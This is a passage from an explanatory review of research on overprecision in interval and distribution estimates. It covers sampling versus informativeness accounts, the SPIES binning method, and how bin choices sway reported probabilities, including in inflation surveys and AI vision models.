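The experiment with 120 shared ranges supported the model's main prediction, but the evaluators were overconfident by 10 points, more than the simulation had produced. Hansson and colleagues suggested that producers and evaluators may have recalled some of the same countries. This is plausible for students at one university, who are likely to think first of the same large or famous countries. If an evaluator recalls exactly the same countries as the producer, the model predicts no difference between the formats. But this explanation makes the model harder to test, because some degree of overlap could account for almost any difference from zero to the full effect.

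A later experiment varied how much people had learned. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, invented incomes for 136 companies in five regions and trained 26 participants on them with feedback. Half of them went through the whole set twice and the other half four times. Everyone then gave best guesses and produced 50%, 80% and 100% ranges.

The participants with more training gave more correct best guesses, but their ranges were no better calibrated. A simulation with five recalled cases fit both groups best. Hansson and colleagues interpreted this as a limit of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. On this account, experience gives people more cases to recall but doesn't let them consider more at once. That would help explain why McKenzie and colleagues' experts gave ranges that were closer to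 the truth but, on percentage questions, hardly more likely to contain it. However, the two groups' ranges differed in width, which the model did not predict, and 13 people per group is too few to show that training has no effect on calibration.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) tested whether people rely on small samples from memory when they give best guesses instead of ranges. In four experiments, participants sometimes guessed values even though they showed, when asked, that they knew those values were the least likely to occur. Such guesses should be rare if people stored a good summary of everything they had seen, but are expected now and then if people draw only a few cases from memory, because some of those cases will be unusual. In a comparison of computational models, sampling limited by short-term memory also predicted the data from all four experiments better than a stored summary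 of a large sample did.

### Ranges as useful answers

Another explanation is that people give up some accuracy to be more informative when they give a range. McKenzie and colleagues guessed that listeners would prefer a narrow range that just misses the answer to a wide one that contains it, and an experiment supports this. Yaniv and Foster asked people to choose between two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the answer was 159. Although only the wide estimate was correct, 90% preferred the narrow one (Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*).

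Yaniv and Foster suggest that people who give estimates learn to meet this preference. To measure how people balance accuracy and precision, the researchers divided the error of an estimate by the width of its range. "120–140" and "130–132" both miss the correct answer, 159, by a similar amount, but the first is off by about 1.5 times its width and the second by 14 times. The second estimate is much worse on this measure because its range is only a tenth as wide.

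They then gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, by marking an interval on one of several scales, from coarse to fine. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, for example, a person could mark a century, a decade or a single year. Another group gave 95% confidence intervals, and the last gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The 95% intervals contained the correct answer only 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the plus-or-minus ranges and 46% for the conversational ones, leaving out answers that covered the entire scale. The ranges did not differ significantly in width across the three groups.

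The ranges were much too narrow to be true 95% intervals. Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which each person in the 95% group would have had to widen their ranges to capture 95% of the answers. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. Widening by 17 would turn an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population into a range from below zero to 740 million, an answer people understandably resist giving.

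But the widths did carry information about how much people knew. In the conversational group, the share of ranges that contained the truth stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest, where it was 100%. If people had used a single scale for every question, that share would have varied from 67% on the next-coarsest scale to 5% on the finest. People evidently chose finer scales for things they knew better. Yaniv and Foster also found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between the width of a range and the size of its error. However, the questions ranged from dates to the height of Mount Everest, and quantities with larger numbers tend to have both wider ranges and larger errors, which would account for some of the correlation.

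The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern use this trade-off to explain why the format matters. On their theory, an answer is more informative the more of the other possible answers it rules out. If we divide the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands, "60 to 80 million" might rule out eight of them and "50 to 100 million" only five, so the wish to be informative pushes people toward narrow ranges. A question about probability doesn't create this pressure. If the possible answers are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on to 100%, then "95%" and "50%" each rule out the other 20, so people can report their uncertainty without seeming unhelpful.

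Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, tested how much of the overconfidence usually found in people's intervals depends on the procedure. They asked people how many of their own and other people's intervals contained the truth, repeated the task, and offered money. These frequency questions and the payment reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. For example, a 50-point gap between the requested 90% and the actual hit rate would shrink to about 18 points. They concluded that people are deeply averse to giving broad intervals, and attributed this to the same trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

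The combined figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. Asking people how many of their ranges are right is a form of evaluation, and the sampling model also predicts that evaluation will reduce overconfidence. Only the effect of payment suggests specifically that people are reluctant to give wide ranges, and the evidence on incentives is mixed. In a 1974 study, Pickhardt and Wallace found that neither course credit nor feedback from a scoring rule changed how often the truth fell outside people's extreme quantiles.

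### Where the explanations disagree

The sampling and trade-off accounts differ most clearly at low confidence levels. If people rely on a small sample, their ranges should be too narrow at every level, including 50%. If they give a comfortably informative range whatever the requested probability, that range will be too narrow for 90% but may be too wide for 50% or 20%. The results from Alpert and Raiffa's students fit the sampling model well. About one in three true values fell inside their 50% ranges, close to the 34% the model predicts with four recalled cases. But Budescu and Du found 50% intervals that were too wide, as we would expect from the trade-off account. Dorst also reports hearing from the psychologist Don Moore about unpublished results in which 20% intervals were too wide.

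The effect of the requested probability on width is just as mixed. In the sampling model, people asked for higher confidence read off more extreme quantiles of the cases they recall, so their ranges should widen, but no further than the most extreme of those cases. With four cases drawn from a bell curve, a 98% interval would on average be only about 1.2 times as wide as an 80% interval. The ratio for Jørgensen's software developers was 1.1, so the model can account for their apparent neglect of the confidence level. It cannot account for the results from students who estimated a programming task. Under the model, their 99% ranges should have been about twice as wide as the 50% ranges, but they were slightly narrower.

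In Hansson and colleagues' experiment with country populations, ranges did widen as the requested confidence rose. Each participant there gave ranges at all three confidence levels, while each programming student saw only one. People may sense how wide ranges should be relative to each other without knowing how wide any one range should be. A fixed preference for informative answers would not produce this pattern on its own, unless being asked for several levels also changes how people interpret the question.

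Teigen and Jørgensen's participants often gave their own "90%" ranges a 50% chance or less of containing the true value, which is hard to explain with the sampling model. If people checked a range against the same recalled cases that had produced it, they would find that it still contained about 90% of them. The model can explain the drop in confidence only if people recall new cases when they evaluate the range. The trade-off account explains the drop directly, because it holds that people never meant the range as a 90% interval. But it does not explain why the revised probabilities were still too high, or why Hansson and colleagues' evaluators were overconfident by 10 points, since neither task rewarded narrow ranges.

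Asking people to check their own ranges can make those ranges worse. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure that the interval between their 25% and 75% quantiles captured half of their probability. In most cases the students narrowed the interval, and the intervals contained only 25% of the true values. If the students had secretly known that their ranges were too narrow, they should have widened them. Rechecking the same recalled cases would not explain the narrowing either.

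The sampling model also makes more specific predictions than the trade-off account. Once a researcher chooses the number of recalled cases, the model predicts the coverage for every confidence level. The trade-off account leaves open how much people value an informative answer, so it can fit a range of almost any width. But small samples alone may not produce errors as large as those Yaniv and Foster found. In the simplified bell-curve version with four recalled cases, people would need to make their 95% intervals about twice as wide, not 17 times as wide. Part of that difference must come from the questions, since errors on general knowledge can be far larger than a bell curve would allow.

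*True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* found that some people's ranges were consistently more overconfident than others', among professional traders and investment bankers as well as students, and that knowledge plus random error could not explain the pattern. A sampling theorist could attribute the differences to memory capacity, and a trade-off theorist to how strongly each person wants to be informative. Both causes could also affect the same person, who could form too narrow a view from a few remembered cases and then narrow the range further to give a useful answer.

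### Is there a better belief behind the range?

Which account is right matters to an analyst who wants to know what someone really believes. If people narrow their ranges to be informative, they already hold a more cautious belief, and a question that removes the pressure to be informative should reveal it. People express low confidence in their own ranges, which supports this view. But even that confidence is too high, so the belief behind the range is also inaccurate, and its probabilities might change again under another question.

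In the sampling model, by contrast, people store remembered cases rather than a finished distribution. Each question prompts them to recall a few cases and build an answer from them. Both the range a person produces and the probability they assign to a given range can accurately describe the recalled cases. The produced range is misleading because quantiles from a small sample are biased. If an analyst asked again, the person might recall different cases and produce a different range.

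None of the experiments on format shows that people hold a stable belief that would produce consistent answers across formats. Most compare group averages, which can look orderly even if each person's answers change from one question to the next. A better test would question the same people in several formats on different days and check whether one distribution per person could account for all their answers, apart from random error.

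There is stronger evidence that people know more than their ranges reveal. Lindskog and colleagues' participants could identify the least likely values, even though they sometimes gave those values as guesses. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, researchers controlled which numbers each person saw, so they knew the right answers. People who reproduced the whole distribution in a graphical interface gave more accurate information than people who answered standard questions about it. This was true even when the researchers wanted only an interval and had to calculate it from the drawing. Those participants had seen the relevant numbers during the experiment, though, an advantage that someone estimating the population of Burma does not have.

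## Does spreading probability over the whole range cure overprecision?

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) introduced Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES) as a treatment for overprecision. Respondents give a whole distribution by assigning probabilities to bins, even when they have no list of numbers to remember. A computer then works out a 90% interval from those probabilities, so respondents never have to produce a range.

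Haran and colleagues expected this method to produce better intervals for several reasons. Respondents must consider extreme values that they might otherwise overlook. They also judge given ranges instead of producing their own. And the bins' probabilities must total 100%, so respondents can't overstate all of them at once.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst divides the possible values into bins.
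2. The respondent gives each bin a probability, and the software accepts only a total of 100%.
3. The program starts with the most probable bin and adds neighboring bins, more probable ones first, as long as the total does not exceed 90%.
4. It then adds just enough of the next bin to reach 90%, treating probability as even within that bin.

Suppose a respondent gives these answers:

| Bin | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
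|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The program starts with 20–30, adds 30–40 to reach 65%, and adds 10–20 to reach 85%. Adding all of 40–50 would bring the total to 95%, so the program adds only half of it, which gives a 90% interval of 10 to 45.

The same answers also yield intervals for other confidence levels. For a 50% interval, the program combines 20–30 with the first two fifths of 30–40, which gives 20 to 34. People who produce ranges often neglect the requested probability, but here the respondent never had to think about one. The 90% interval is 2.5 times as wide as the 50% interval, which is about the ratio for a bell curve.

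The interval from 10 to 45 leaves out 5% of the probability on each side by coincidence. If the respondent had given 2% to the lowest bin and 23% to the next, the program would have returned 10 to 42, with 2% below and 8% above. The program uses as few bins as possible, so its intervals are closer to the shortest 90% interval than to the equal-tailed one.

SPIES can make people consider extreme values only if the bins include them. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, that asked users how fast a home would gain value and rejected any number below zero. Between 2007 and 2010, average US house prices fell, at one point by 12% a year. If an analyst had also started the SPIES bins at zero, respondents could not have assigned any probability to a fall.

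### Three experiments with SPIES

Haran and colleagues first asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person answered in three formats, in random order: a 90% interval, separate 5% and 95% quantiles, and nine SPIES bins. They then asked 116 people recruited online to forecast the high temperature in Washington, DC, 92 using SPIES and 24 giving a 90% interval. Finally, 334 people in a laboratory estimated when 16 US presidents of the twentieth century were first elected, using SPIES for eight presidents and 90% intervals for the other eight.

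| Quantity | True values | Coverage of SPIES intervals | Coverage of produced intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature | 67–73°F | 88% | 74% |
| Washington temperature | 31–40°F | 74% | 29% |
| Year of first election | 16 years, 1904–1992 | 77% | 54% |

SPIES intervals contained the truth more often than directly produced intervals in every experiment, but the share that did so came close to the intended 90% only in Pittsburgh. SPIES intervals were also wider, averaging 32°F in Pittsburgh, compared with 24°F for produced intervals, and 36 years for the election questions, compared with 18. In Washington, their width also depended on how the researchers drew the bins. The midpoints of SPIES intervals were not significantly closer to the truth than those of produced intervals in any of the experiments.

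In Pittsburgh, the intervals formed from separate quantiles had an average width of 33°F, slightly more than the SPIES intervals, but contained the truth only 74% of the time. Their widths varied far more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 22°F against 12°F for SPIES. Eight of the intervals extended beyond the outer limits that the researchers had set for SPIES, which raised the average width without helping anyone else's interval contain the truth. Since erratic widths reduce coverage, part of SPIES's advantage may come from the bins, which kept people's answers within similar limits.

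### What the extra coverage is worth

The temperature results rest on very few independent outcomes. If 100 forecasters all give the same, perfectly calibrated 90% interval for one day, coverage on that day will be either 100% or 0%. Only a record of many days could show that such intervals are calibrated. In Pittsburgh, the highs on all the forecast days were within six degrees of each other. The 88% is therefore roughly the share of intervals that included temperatures around 70°F, and an unusual cold spell could have made it much lower with the same answers.

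The election experiment removes much of this problem. Its 16 true values were spread across most of the century. Both formats accepted only years from 1900 to 1999, so the SPIES bins gave no extra hint about which values were plausible.

However, the higher coverage cannot show that SPIES draws out more knowledge, since someone who put 10% in every decade would also capture about 90% of the answers. A rough calculation suggests that the extra width is enough to explain the improvement. If people's errors follow a bell curve and their ranges all have the same width, doubling that width will raise coverage from 54% to 86%. The SPIES intervals for election years were twice as wide as the produced ones but reached only 77%. For Pittsburgh, the same calculation predicts 87%, and SPIES reached 88%.

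Extra width is still an improvement when ranges are too narrow. Under the same assumptions, doubling the width of the election intervals would improve their average interval score from about 83 to 51. An analyst could do this to the ranges people produced, but would have to know in advance that two was a suitable factor. SPIES widens the intervals without requiring the analyst to choose a factor. A better test of whether it draws out more knowledge would be to check if its intervals are wider for the presidents a person knows least about.

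Haran and colleagues argued that SPIES changes how people think as well as how they answer. Participants who had already used SPIES for eight presidents gave intervals averaging 21 years for the other eight, compared with 16 years for participants who gave intervals first. Their intervals did not widen over the course of a set, which counts against the idea that people became less sure as the quiz went on. But the increase closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 36-year SPIES intervals.

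Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, could not replicate this carryover in what they considered a cleaner test. They asked 1,915 people to estimate what share of other participants had a given preference or habit. Half first filled in a distribution, and then everyone gave a 90% interval for the same quantity. The intervals averaged 29 percentage points in both groups, although the distributions implied intervals of 40 points. The original test looked for an effect on new questions instead. Still, this result shows that one answer may have little effect on the next, even when both describe the same quantity.

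### More confident after filling in the bins

Hu and Simmons also questioned whether wider SPIES intervals mean that people are less confident. A respondent who sees ten bins may feel obliged to assign some probability to most of them, including some they consider impossible. This would widen the calculated interval without any change in belief.

To avoid the problem, they measured confidence the same way for everyone. They ran ten preregistered experiments with about 11,000 participants in total. Participants predicted the results of upcoming football and basketball games or the preferences of other participants. Some also filled in a distribution, and in several experiments others gave a 90% interval. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and stated the probability that it was right or nearly right. In one experiment, participants could also bet a 20-cent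 bonus on being within five points of a football team's score.

Hu and Simmons expected that filling in a distribution would reduce people's confidence, but it usually increased it. In the experiment with bets, football fans who filled in a distribution rated their confidence 0.6 points higher than fans who gave only a best guess. They also gave a higher probability, by 4 percentage points, that their prediction would be within five points. They were 7 percentage points more likely to bet, although that difference could be due to chance. The fans had little reason for extra confidence, since people on average expected a 61% chance of being within five points and only 38% of predictions were.

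The increase did not depend on whether people made their prediction before or after filling in the distribution. Two experiments found no effect. In the others, stated probabilities rose by about 2 to 5 percentage points, though not every increase was statistically significant. The effect was small compared with participants' existing overconfidence, and it was usually largest for their first prediction. All the participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts might respond differently.

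In later experiments designed to find the cause, some participants ticked the bins that might contain the answer but gave no probabilities. This slightly lowered their confidence ratings in one experiment and had no reliable effect in two others. When people ticked the bins and then gave probabilities, their stated probability of being right rose. Hu and Simmons concluded that assigning the probabilities makes people more confident. Most participants put more than half of the total probability in the three bins nearest their best guess, so the finished chart seemed to confirm what they already thought.

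These experiments also supported the suspicion that people assign probability to bins they consider impossible. More than 60% of the participants who did both tasks gave some probability to a bin they had not ticked as possible. But some may have taken "possible" to mean "reasonably likely", or thought of something new between the two tasks.

#### Do the results conflict?

Coverage and confidence in a best guess depend on different parts of a distribution. The width of a 90% interval depends heavily on how much probability lies far from the center, while the chance of being nearly right depends on how much lies close to the best guess. Both can rise together, as in this example:

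| Bin | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 5% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| After | 5% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

A respondent whose best guess is 35 raises their confidence of being within five units from 40% to 50%, but their 90% interval also widens, from 20–50 to 10–60. Hu and Simmons found both effects in their data. In most of the experiments where they could compare the formats, the distributions implied wider 90% intervals than people stated directly, as Haran and colleagues had found.

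Another reason is that people do not seem to use their distribution when they later rate their confidence. In one of the preference experiments, participants who gave a best guess and then filled in a distribution put an average of 35% of their probability in the ten-point bin containing that guess. They then said there was a 51% chance that the guess was within five percentage points of the truth, a range almost as wide as the bin. The guesses were that close only 23% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a guess need not lie in the middle of its bin, but participants seem to have been much less overconfident in their distributions than in the answers that followed.

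The evidence therefore supports SPIES as a way to record uncertainty, provided that the analyst uses the distribution rather than the respondent's later statement of confidence. But it gives little reason to expect that filling in a distribution will make a decision-maker more cautious.

Hu and Simmons also argue that interval widths are a poor measure of confidence in general. In the experiment with bets, people's ratings and stated probabilities predicted who would bet (with correlations of 0.28), while the widths of their intervals hardly did (−0.05 for stated intervals and −0.11 for those calculated from distributions). But the bet was on being within five points of the best guess, which favored questions about that outcome. A bet on an extreme score would have been a fairer test of the intervals.

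### Too flat for coin flips

The evidence so far suggests that people's distributions are too narrow, but for chance events with known odds, they can be too wide. In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people how likely different outcomes of such events were. One of their devices was a Galton board, in which a ball bounces through rows of pegs and lands in one of several slots. Most balls land near the middle, but people spread their probabilities too evenly over the slots.

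*Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* (Urminsky, 2014) reports a similar error with coin flips. Participants gave the probability of each possible number of heads in ten flips, or of each outcome in an equivalent story about soccer kicks or a survey. On average, they correctly centered their distributions on five. But the variance of their distributions, which measures spread, averaged 4.9, while the correct value is 2.5. Some people had given every outcome about the same probability. After Urminsky removed these and other implausible answers, the average variance was still 3.6.

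The distributions had too much probability at the extremes, such as zero or ten heads, and slightly too much at exactly five. They had too little at three, four, six and seven. This resembles the "after" row in the table above, with a higher peak and heavier tails. Training in statistics reduced the error but did not remove it. The distributions from 87 business students who had taken at least one statistics course had an average variance of 3.7.

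Participants did better with the heights of American men, which, when divided into 11 bins, have almost the same distribution as the results of ten coin flips. When Urminsky showed people six charts, 43% picked the most accurate one for heights, compared with about a quarter for coin flips and the equivalent stories. People have seen thousands of men but have probably never recorded many sets of ten flips. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* also found that people were accurate when they reproduced numbers they had seen, and in *Wide of the mark*, experience made the distributions people gave for chance events less flat.

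Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) showed that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for events they consider knowable in principle than for events they consider random. Consistent with this, Moore and colleagues also found that participants gave less flat distributions when the question presented the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge rather than as chance.

The distributions people report for chance events can also be too peaked. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) told participants that every value in a range was equally likely, and people still tended to report a peak in the middle. People may therefore start from a hump with some probability on either side, whatever the true distribution is. Their answer would then be too flat if the true distribution has a steep hump and too peaked if it has none.

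### Too wide and too narrow at once

In the Galton board results, people's distributions were wider than the real one, yet their intervals still contained the outcome less often than they should have. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the real variation in outcomes, such as the differences between workers' commute times in Atlanta. Epistemic uncertainty is a person's imperfect knowledge of that variation, including where its center lies. A well-calibrated distribution has to allow for both, so it must be wider than the real one unless the person knows the real one exactly.

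Suppose that commute times in a city follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and that people's guesses about the average are themselves off by a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The two sources of error combine to give a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 minutes.

If someone reports a distribution with a standard deviation of 12 when the real one is 10, the reported distribution is too wide, but its 90% interval will contain a randomly chosen worker's commute only 84% of the time. If they report the correct standard deviation of 10, the interval will contain it only 76% of the time.

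Soll and colleagues asked 594 people about commute times, education, home prices, household incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen American cities. For each topic, participants spread probability over a set of bins for one randomly chosen case. The researchers scored how concentrated the answers were, from 0 if every bin got the same probability to 1 if a single bin got all of it.

People's distributions scored 0.44 on average and the real distributions scored 0.40, so people had a good sense of how much the world varies. But their judgments of which bins were most likely were only accurate enough to justify a score of 0.24. On average, they were about 10 percentage points too confident in their favorite bins.

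Half of the participants also learned the median for each city, which made their distributions more accurate. If people allowed for their ignorance, those who did not know the median should have given wider distributions. But the concentration scores were almost identical, at 0.43 with the median and 0.44 without it. In a follow-up with 672 people, Soll and colleagues made the missing knowledge harder to overlook by telling some participants the most common bin for three questions, then announcing that they would stop. These participants did not widen their distributions any more than the others.

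Another experiment isolated the mistake by asking 960 people about a single bin. One group chose the bin they thought was most common (for example, 15–29 minutes for commutes in Atlanta) and estimated the chance that a random worker's commute would fall in it. Another group estimated the share of workers in the most common bin, whichever bin that was. The first estimate should be lower, because someone in the first group might have chosen the wrong bin.

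| | Average estimate | Average true share |
|---|---|---|
| Most common bin, whichever it is | 42% | 41% |
| Bin the participant chose | 41% | 28% |

People estimated the size of the largest bin almost perfectly. They then gave nearly the same probability to the bin they had chosen, as though their choice could not be wrong.

They took some account of their ignorance. When asked how confident they were of having chosen correctly, people who said "not at all" gave their bin a low probability, and only their probabilities were well calibrated. But people who were very confident gave their chosen bin a higher probability than equally confident people in the other group gave to the most common bin. That makes no sense, because no bin can be more likely than the most common one. Soll and colleagues suggest that people average their confidence in their own knowledge with their sense of how much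 outcomes vary. Confidence in having chosen the right bin would then raise the probability, when it should only remove a reason to lower it.

This helps explain why SPIES reduces overprecision without curing it. The bins prompt people to consider the full range of possible outcomes, and people often judge how much outcomes vary quite well. But the format doesn't prompt them to widen their distribution to allow for the chance that they centered it in the wrong place. That error is small for ten coin flips, because everyone knows that five heads is the middle, so people's distributions can be too wide. When people must also guess where the center is, even a distribution that matches the real variation will be too narrow.

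The choice of standard therefore affects who counts as overprecise. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (April 2026) announced a study that will ask people and large language models for belief distributions and treat a distribution as overprecise if it has less spread than the true one. By that standard, the person who gave a standard deviation of 12 minutes for commute times would not be overprecise, although their 90% interval would contain the truth only 84% of the time.

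## Do the bins themselves change the answer?

An analyst can usually divide the possible outcomes into bins in many reasonable ways, and the choice affects the probabilities people report. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people give the same event a higher total probability when the analyst lists it as several bins than when it has only one. This effect is called partition dependence.

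Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed bin the same probability, as someone with no knowledge of the subject would. They then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turned this idea into a weighted average. For an event that covers k of the n bins, it amounts to

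reported probability = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × p

where p is the probability that the person's own knowledge supports and w is the weight on the equal split. If w is 0, the bins make no difference. If w is 1, the person is only counting bins.

Suppose a planner is estimating how many hospital beds a city will need next month, and w is 0.3. The analyst first offers three bins, then splits the top one into three.

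| Beds needed | Planner's own belief | Reported with three bins | Reported with five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 30% | 31% | 27% |
| 100–200 | 50% | 45% | 41% |
| Above 200 | 20% | 24% | 32% in total |

With three bins, one of them above 200 beds, the planner reports a probability of 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 20% = 24% for more than 200 beds. With five bins, three of them above 200, the planner reports 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. An analyst who had both answers could calculate the weight of 0.3 and then the planner's own estimate of 20%. Clemen and Ulu also used their model to develop a method for reducing the bias.

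In the first two of five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for both separate events and quantities on a continuous scale. In the next two, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, as we would expect if people rely more on an equal split when they know less. The last study found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, so expertise in handling probabilities does not remove it.

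Earlier researchers had seen something similar with fault trees, which list the ways a system can fail. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, people moved too little probability to "all other problems". Proposed explanations were that people overlook unlisted causes, interpret vague categories differently, or take the list as a hint about what the researcher considers important. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for their own results.

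The wording of a question can suggest a partition even when it lists no bins. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated four studies of such wording effects and mostly reproduced them, although the effects were weaker and one study found no consistent support. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) extended the finding to prices in markets, where traders have money at stake.

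### Wider bins, wider intervals

If an analyst cuts every bin in half, the formula predicts almost no change, because a given range still covers the same share of the bins. Haran and colleagues tested this kind of change in their Washington temperature experiment. The 92 people who used SPIES saw either 10 or 20 bins that together spanned either 100°F or 200°F, plus an open bin at each end. Haran's dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, gives the results for each version, and the coverage figures imply the group sizes.

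| Range and number of bins | Width of one bin | People | Average width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100°F, 20 bins | 5°F | 21 | 25.5°F | 62% |
| 100°F, 10 bins | 10°F | 21 | 33.4°F | 81% |
| 200°F, 20 bins | 10°F | 26 | 33.5°F | 69% |
| 200°F, 10 bins | 20°F | 24 | 45.0°F | 83% |

Both the range and the number of bins significantly affected the width of the intervals. But the two versions with 10°F bins produced almost identical widths, even though one covered twice the range. The width of a single bin seems to be what matters. Each time the bin width doubled, the intervals became about a third wider.

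Some of that increase comes from assuming that probability is spread evenly within each bin, which widens the calculated interval more when the bins are wide. A bell-curve belief that gives an interval of about 25°F with the narrowest bins would give about 28°F with 10°F bins and 35°F with 20°F bins. The rest of the increase came from how people answered. People with 20 bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people with 10. To cover the same temperatures, they would have needed to use about twice as many bins as the people with 10, but they used only about one and a half times as many.

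Neither the range nor the number of bins had a significant effect on coverage, and Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES works well however the analyst draws the bins. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. Coverage was 82% with 10 bins and 66% with 20, a difference of 16 points (p = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −1 to 34). With about 46 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 25 points or more, or about 36 points for a comparison between two of the four versions. Detecting a true difference of 16 points reliably would have taken about 230 people.

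### Moving the bins in an inflation survey

Central banks ask households to assign probabilities to ranges, or bins, of possible inflation over the next year. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, asked 1,301 Americans this question in December 2021, when prices had risen 7.2% over the previous year. Each person saw one of 13 sets of bins, with about 100 people per set. The standard set, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's household survey, has eight bins between −12% and 12%, narrower near the middle, and an open bin at each end.

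When the researchers shifted the whole scale, people's answers shifted in the same direction. With the standard bins, people put 9% of their probability on falling prices. That figure rose to 36% when every boundary was 12 points lower. It fell to 3% when every boundary was 12 points higher. The average forecast was −0.3% with the lowest scale and 8.2% with the highest.

Everyone then said whether they expected prices to rise or fall, and by how much. Shifting the bins made no significant difference to either answer. Nearly everyone who saw the lowest scale expected prices to rise, although they had just put more than a third of their probability on a fall. The bins apparently changed the distribution people reported without changing their expectations.

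Stretching the scale made people appear less certain.

| Range of the closed bins | Average forecast | Average standard deviation of a person's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| −3% to 3% | 2.6% | 1.1 points |
| −6% to 6% | 4.6% | 1.8 points |
| −12% to 12% (standard) | 5.6% | 3.1 points |
| −24% to 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 points |
| −48% to 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 points |

People used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were. If they had been reporting a fixed belief, they would have used fewer bins when the bins were wider. For example, someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three of the standard bins but only one of the widest.

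The figures in the table depend on an assumption about how far the open bins extend, which matters most for the narrowest scale. Becker and colleagues therefore also compared the probability that people gave to the same range of inflation when the bins differed. The probability given to inflation between −8% and 8% fell from 68% with the standard bins to 53% with the widest. The probability given to inflation between −2% and 2% doubled from 13% with the standard bins to 26% with the narrowest.

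In the remaining versions, the researchers kept the overall range and only cut or merged bins near the middle. This is the most direct test of partition dependence:

| Range of inflation | Probability with standard bins | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| −8% to 8% | 68% (six bins) | 59% (two bins) |
| −4% to 4% | 34% (four bins) | 27% (two bins) |
| −2% to 2% | 13% (two bins) | 17% (four bins) |

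The last difference was only borderline significant, but an even finer division raised the probability of a value between −2% and 2% to 20%, a clearly significant increase. In the weighted-average formula, the three changes in the table imply weights of about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 on the equal split.

But the formula does not fit the rest of the survey. Five of the ten standard bins were for falling prices. A weight of 0.3 on an equal split would have given those five at least 15% of the probability, but people gave them only 9%. People probably set aside the bins they found implausible and then divided their probability too evenly among the others. That would also explain why doubling the range of the SPIES bins made no difference when it only added temperatures that nobody expected. So an analyst cannot safely correct the bias by applying one weight to every bin.

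Becker and colleagues found little sign that education, financial literacy or knowledge of the central bank's inflation target reduced these effects. This need not contradict Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge, since a financially literate person may still know little about next year's inflation, and groups of 100 are small for this comparison. Two of the changes to the bins had similar effects in a survey of about 4,000 German households. Professional forecasters are affected too. Becker and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Glas and Hartmann of a long-running survey in which the bins became half as wide. The forecasters used only slightly more bins after the change, and their apparent uncertainty dropped noticeably.

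A central bank that redraws its bins could therefore mistake the effect of the new bins for a change in public opinion. Becker and colleagues (2026 version) warn that the bins can create spurious changes in reported uncertainty. Keeping the old bins does not solve the problem when inflation moves away from the middle of the scale. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments in which moving the scale closer to households' current expectations improved the quality of their answers. However, the moved bins may pull people's answers toward what they or the analyst already expected.

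Another check is to ask the same people the question without bins. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (2024) compared American households' answers to a question with bins with their answers to a question about scenarios. Their distributions for inflation differed between the two formats, and the gap was smaller for unemployment.

### Merged options in models

Some AI models also give an event less probability when a question presents it as one option instead of several. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tested vision decision models, which answer a multiple-choice question about an image by giving each option a probability instead of writing text. One question asked where a guitar was relative to a dog. The smallest model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 98%. When the researchers merged "upper left" and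 "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 31% and chose "center".

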